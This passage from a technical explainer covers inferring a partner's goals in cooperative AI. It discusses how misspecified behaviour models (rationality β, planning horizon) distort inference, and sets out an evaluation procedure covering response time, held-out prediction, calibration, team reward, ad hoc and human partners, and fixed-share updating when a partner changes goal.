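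The divergence is the extra surprise per action from using the assumed model instead of the true one. The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more sharply on their values. The condition, log-concavity, roughly means that once an action starts becoming less attractive as some value increases, further increases in that value can't make the action more attractive again. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

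Simulations of short-sighted or overconfident people followed this pattern, as did a test based on ten people who landed a simulated spacecraft and tended to misjudge gravity. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to their real behaviour.

Later theoretical results are less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many standard models are not robust to a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future or what they can achieve with each action. These findings don't contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because it assumes log-concavity and that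 the data would identify the person's values if the model were right.

A short list of goals leaves less room for error than an unrestricted set of values, but the kind of mistake still matters. If the partner in a long corridor has a β of 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, then after three steps to the left the observer assigns the tomato a probability of 0.998 instead of 0.95. The observer still ranks the goals correctly and chooses the right action in the payoff example.

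A wrong assumption about planning can reverse the ranking of the partner's likely goals. A cook who thinks only a few steps ahead may walk to a nearby plate without considering the vegetables across the room, and an observer who assumes the cook considered both may conclude that the cook prefers plates. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming soft-max choice harmed inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did.

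A designer can check for this by repeating the inference with different values of β, with a shorter planning horizon, and assuming the partner hasn't seen the whole kitchen. If the recommended action stays the same, the designer probably doesn't need to settle which assumption is right. If changing one assumption changes the action, the designer should investigate that assumption.

### A test procedure

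The following tests evaluate each part of an observer separately, because a single score can't show which part needs improvement. The tests that need the least preparation come first.

| Test | What failure looks like | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average and slowest response time | The observer responds to a situation that has already changed | The number of hypotheses or the planner's limits |
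| Prediction of held-out actions | The model predicts new partners no better than guessing | The assumptions about how the partner plans and what it knows |
| Calibration | Intentions given a probability of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time | β, the prior, or the rule for forgetting old evidence |
| Team reward | Predictions are good, but the team does no better than if the observer ignored its partner | The rule that turns the estimate into an action |
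| Ad hoc partners | Scores fall sharply when a stranger replaces a copy | The training partners or the list of hypotheses |
| Human partners | The observer works with artificial strangers but not with people | The model of human behaviour, using recordings of people |
| Partner changes goal midway | The observer keeps helping with the old goal | The rule for forgetting, or the rule for interrupting a plan |

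**Response time.** The kitchen task should keep running while the observer computes, because a slow planner can lose more time than its better plans save. Average response time can hide occasional late updates. If one update in 200 is late, 39% of 100-step tasks will include at least one late update. The observer also needs a safe default action for when an update is late.

The designer should test the model's action predictions on partners whose data were not used to fit it, because steps from the same person are too similar to make a fair test. With six possible actions, uniform guessing has an average surprise (negative log probability) of ln 6, or 1.79, and a model with a higher average predicts worse than guessing. The average can also be this high because the partner's goal is missing from the model's list, so the designer should check the list before changing the planner.

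To check calibration, the designer collects all the occasions when the observer gave an intention a probability of about 90% and counts how often that intention was correct. With artificial partners the true intention is known, and with people the designer can usually infer it from what the person picks up next. If the intention was correct only 60% of the time, the observer in the plate example would fetch the lettuce expecting 9 points but average 6, when fetching the plate would have earned 7.

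**Team reward.** It helps to run two more versions of the observer, one that knows the partner's true intention and one that ignores the partner. If the observer scores 80, the informed version 84 and the one that ignores the partner 60, perfect knowledge of the intention would add only four points, so the inference is probably good enough. If the informed version scored only 62, the problem would be how the observer chooses its actions.

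Small differences take many runs to confirm. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, reliably detecting a difference of four points takes about 400 runs of each version. Using the same random seeds for both can reduce this number.

**Ad hoc and human partners.** A designer can test first with partner agents from separate training runs, then with agents trained by other methods and bots that imitate people. Human partners should come last because they are the hardest to recruit, but nothing else can replace them. People also learn during the test, so each person should meet the agents being tested in a random order. The designer should limit those agents to human speed, as the TALENTS study did, so that a fast agent doesn't win just by doing most of the work itself.

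In one test, the designer changes the partner's goal halfway through and measures how many steps pass before the observer's estimate changes, and how many more pass before its action does. If the estimate is slow to change, the observer is still relying on old evidence. If only the action is slow, the observer needs a better rule for interrupting its current action, a problem Bayes-BeliefAgent tries to fix.

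TALENTS deals with estimates that are slow to change by using a method called fixed share. After every update, the observer divides a small part of the total probability equally among the candidates, so none of them falls too close to zero. Suppose a partner in a long corridor takes ten steps towards the tomato, then turns around for the lettuce. With β at 1, ordinary Bayesian updating favours the lettuce only after 11 steps back. If the observer shares out 2% of the probability at each step, the lettuce has a probability of 0.83 after three steps back. But the observer can then never be more than 99% sure of the tomato, which matters only if a mistake would be very serious.
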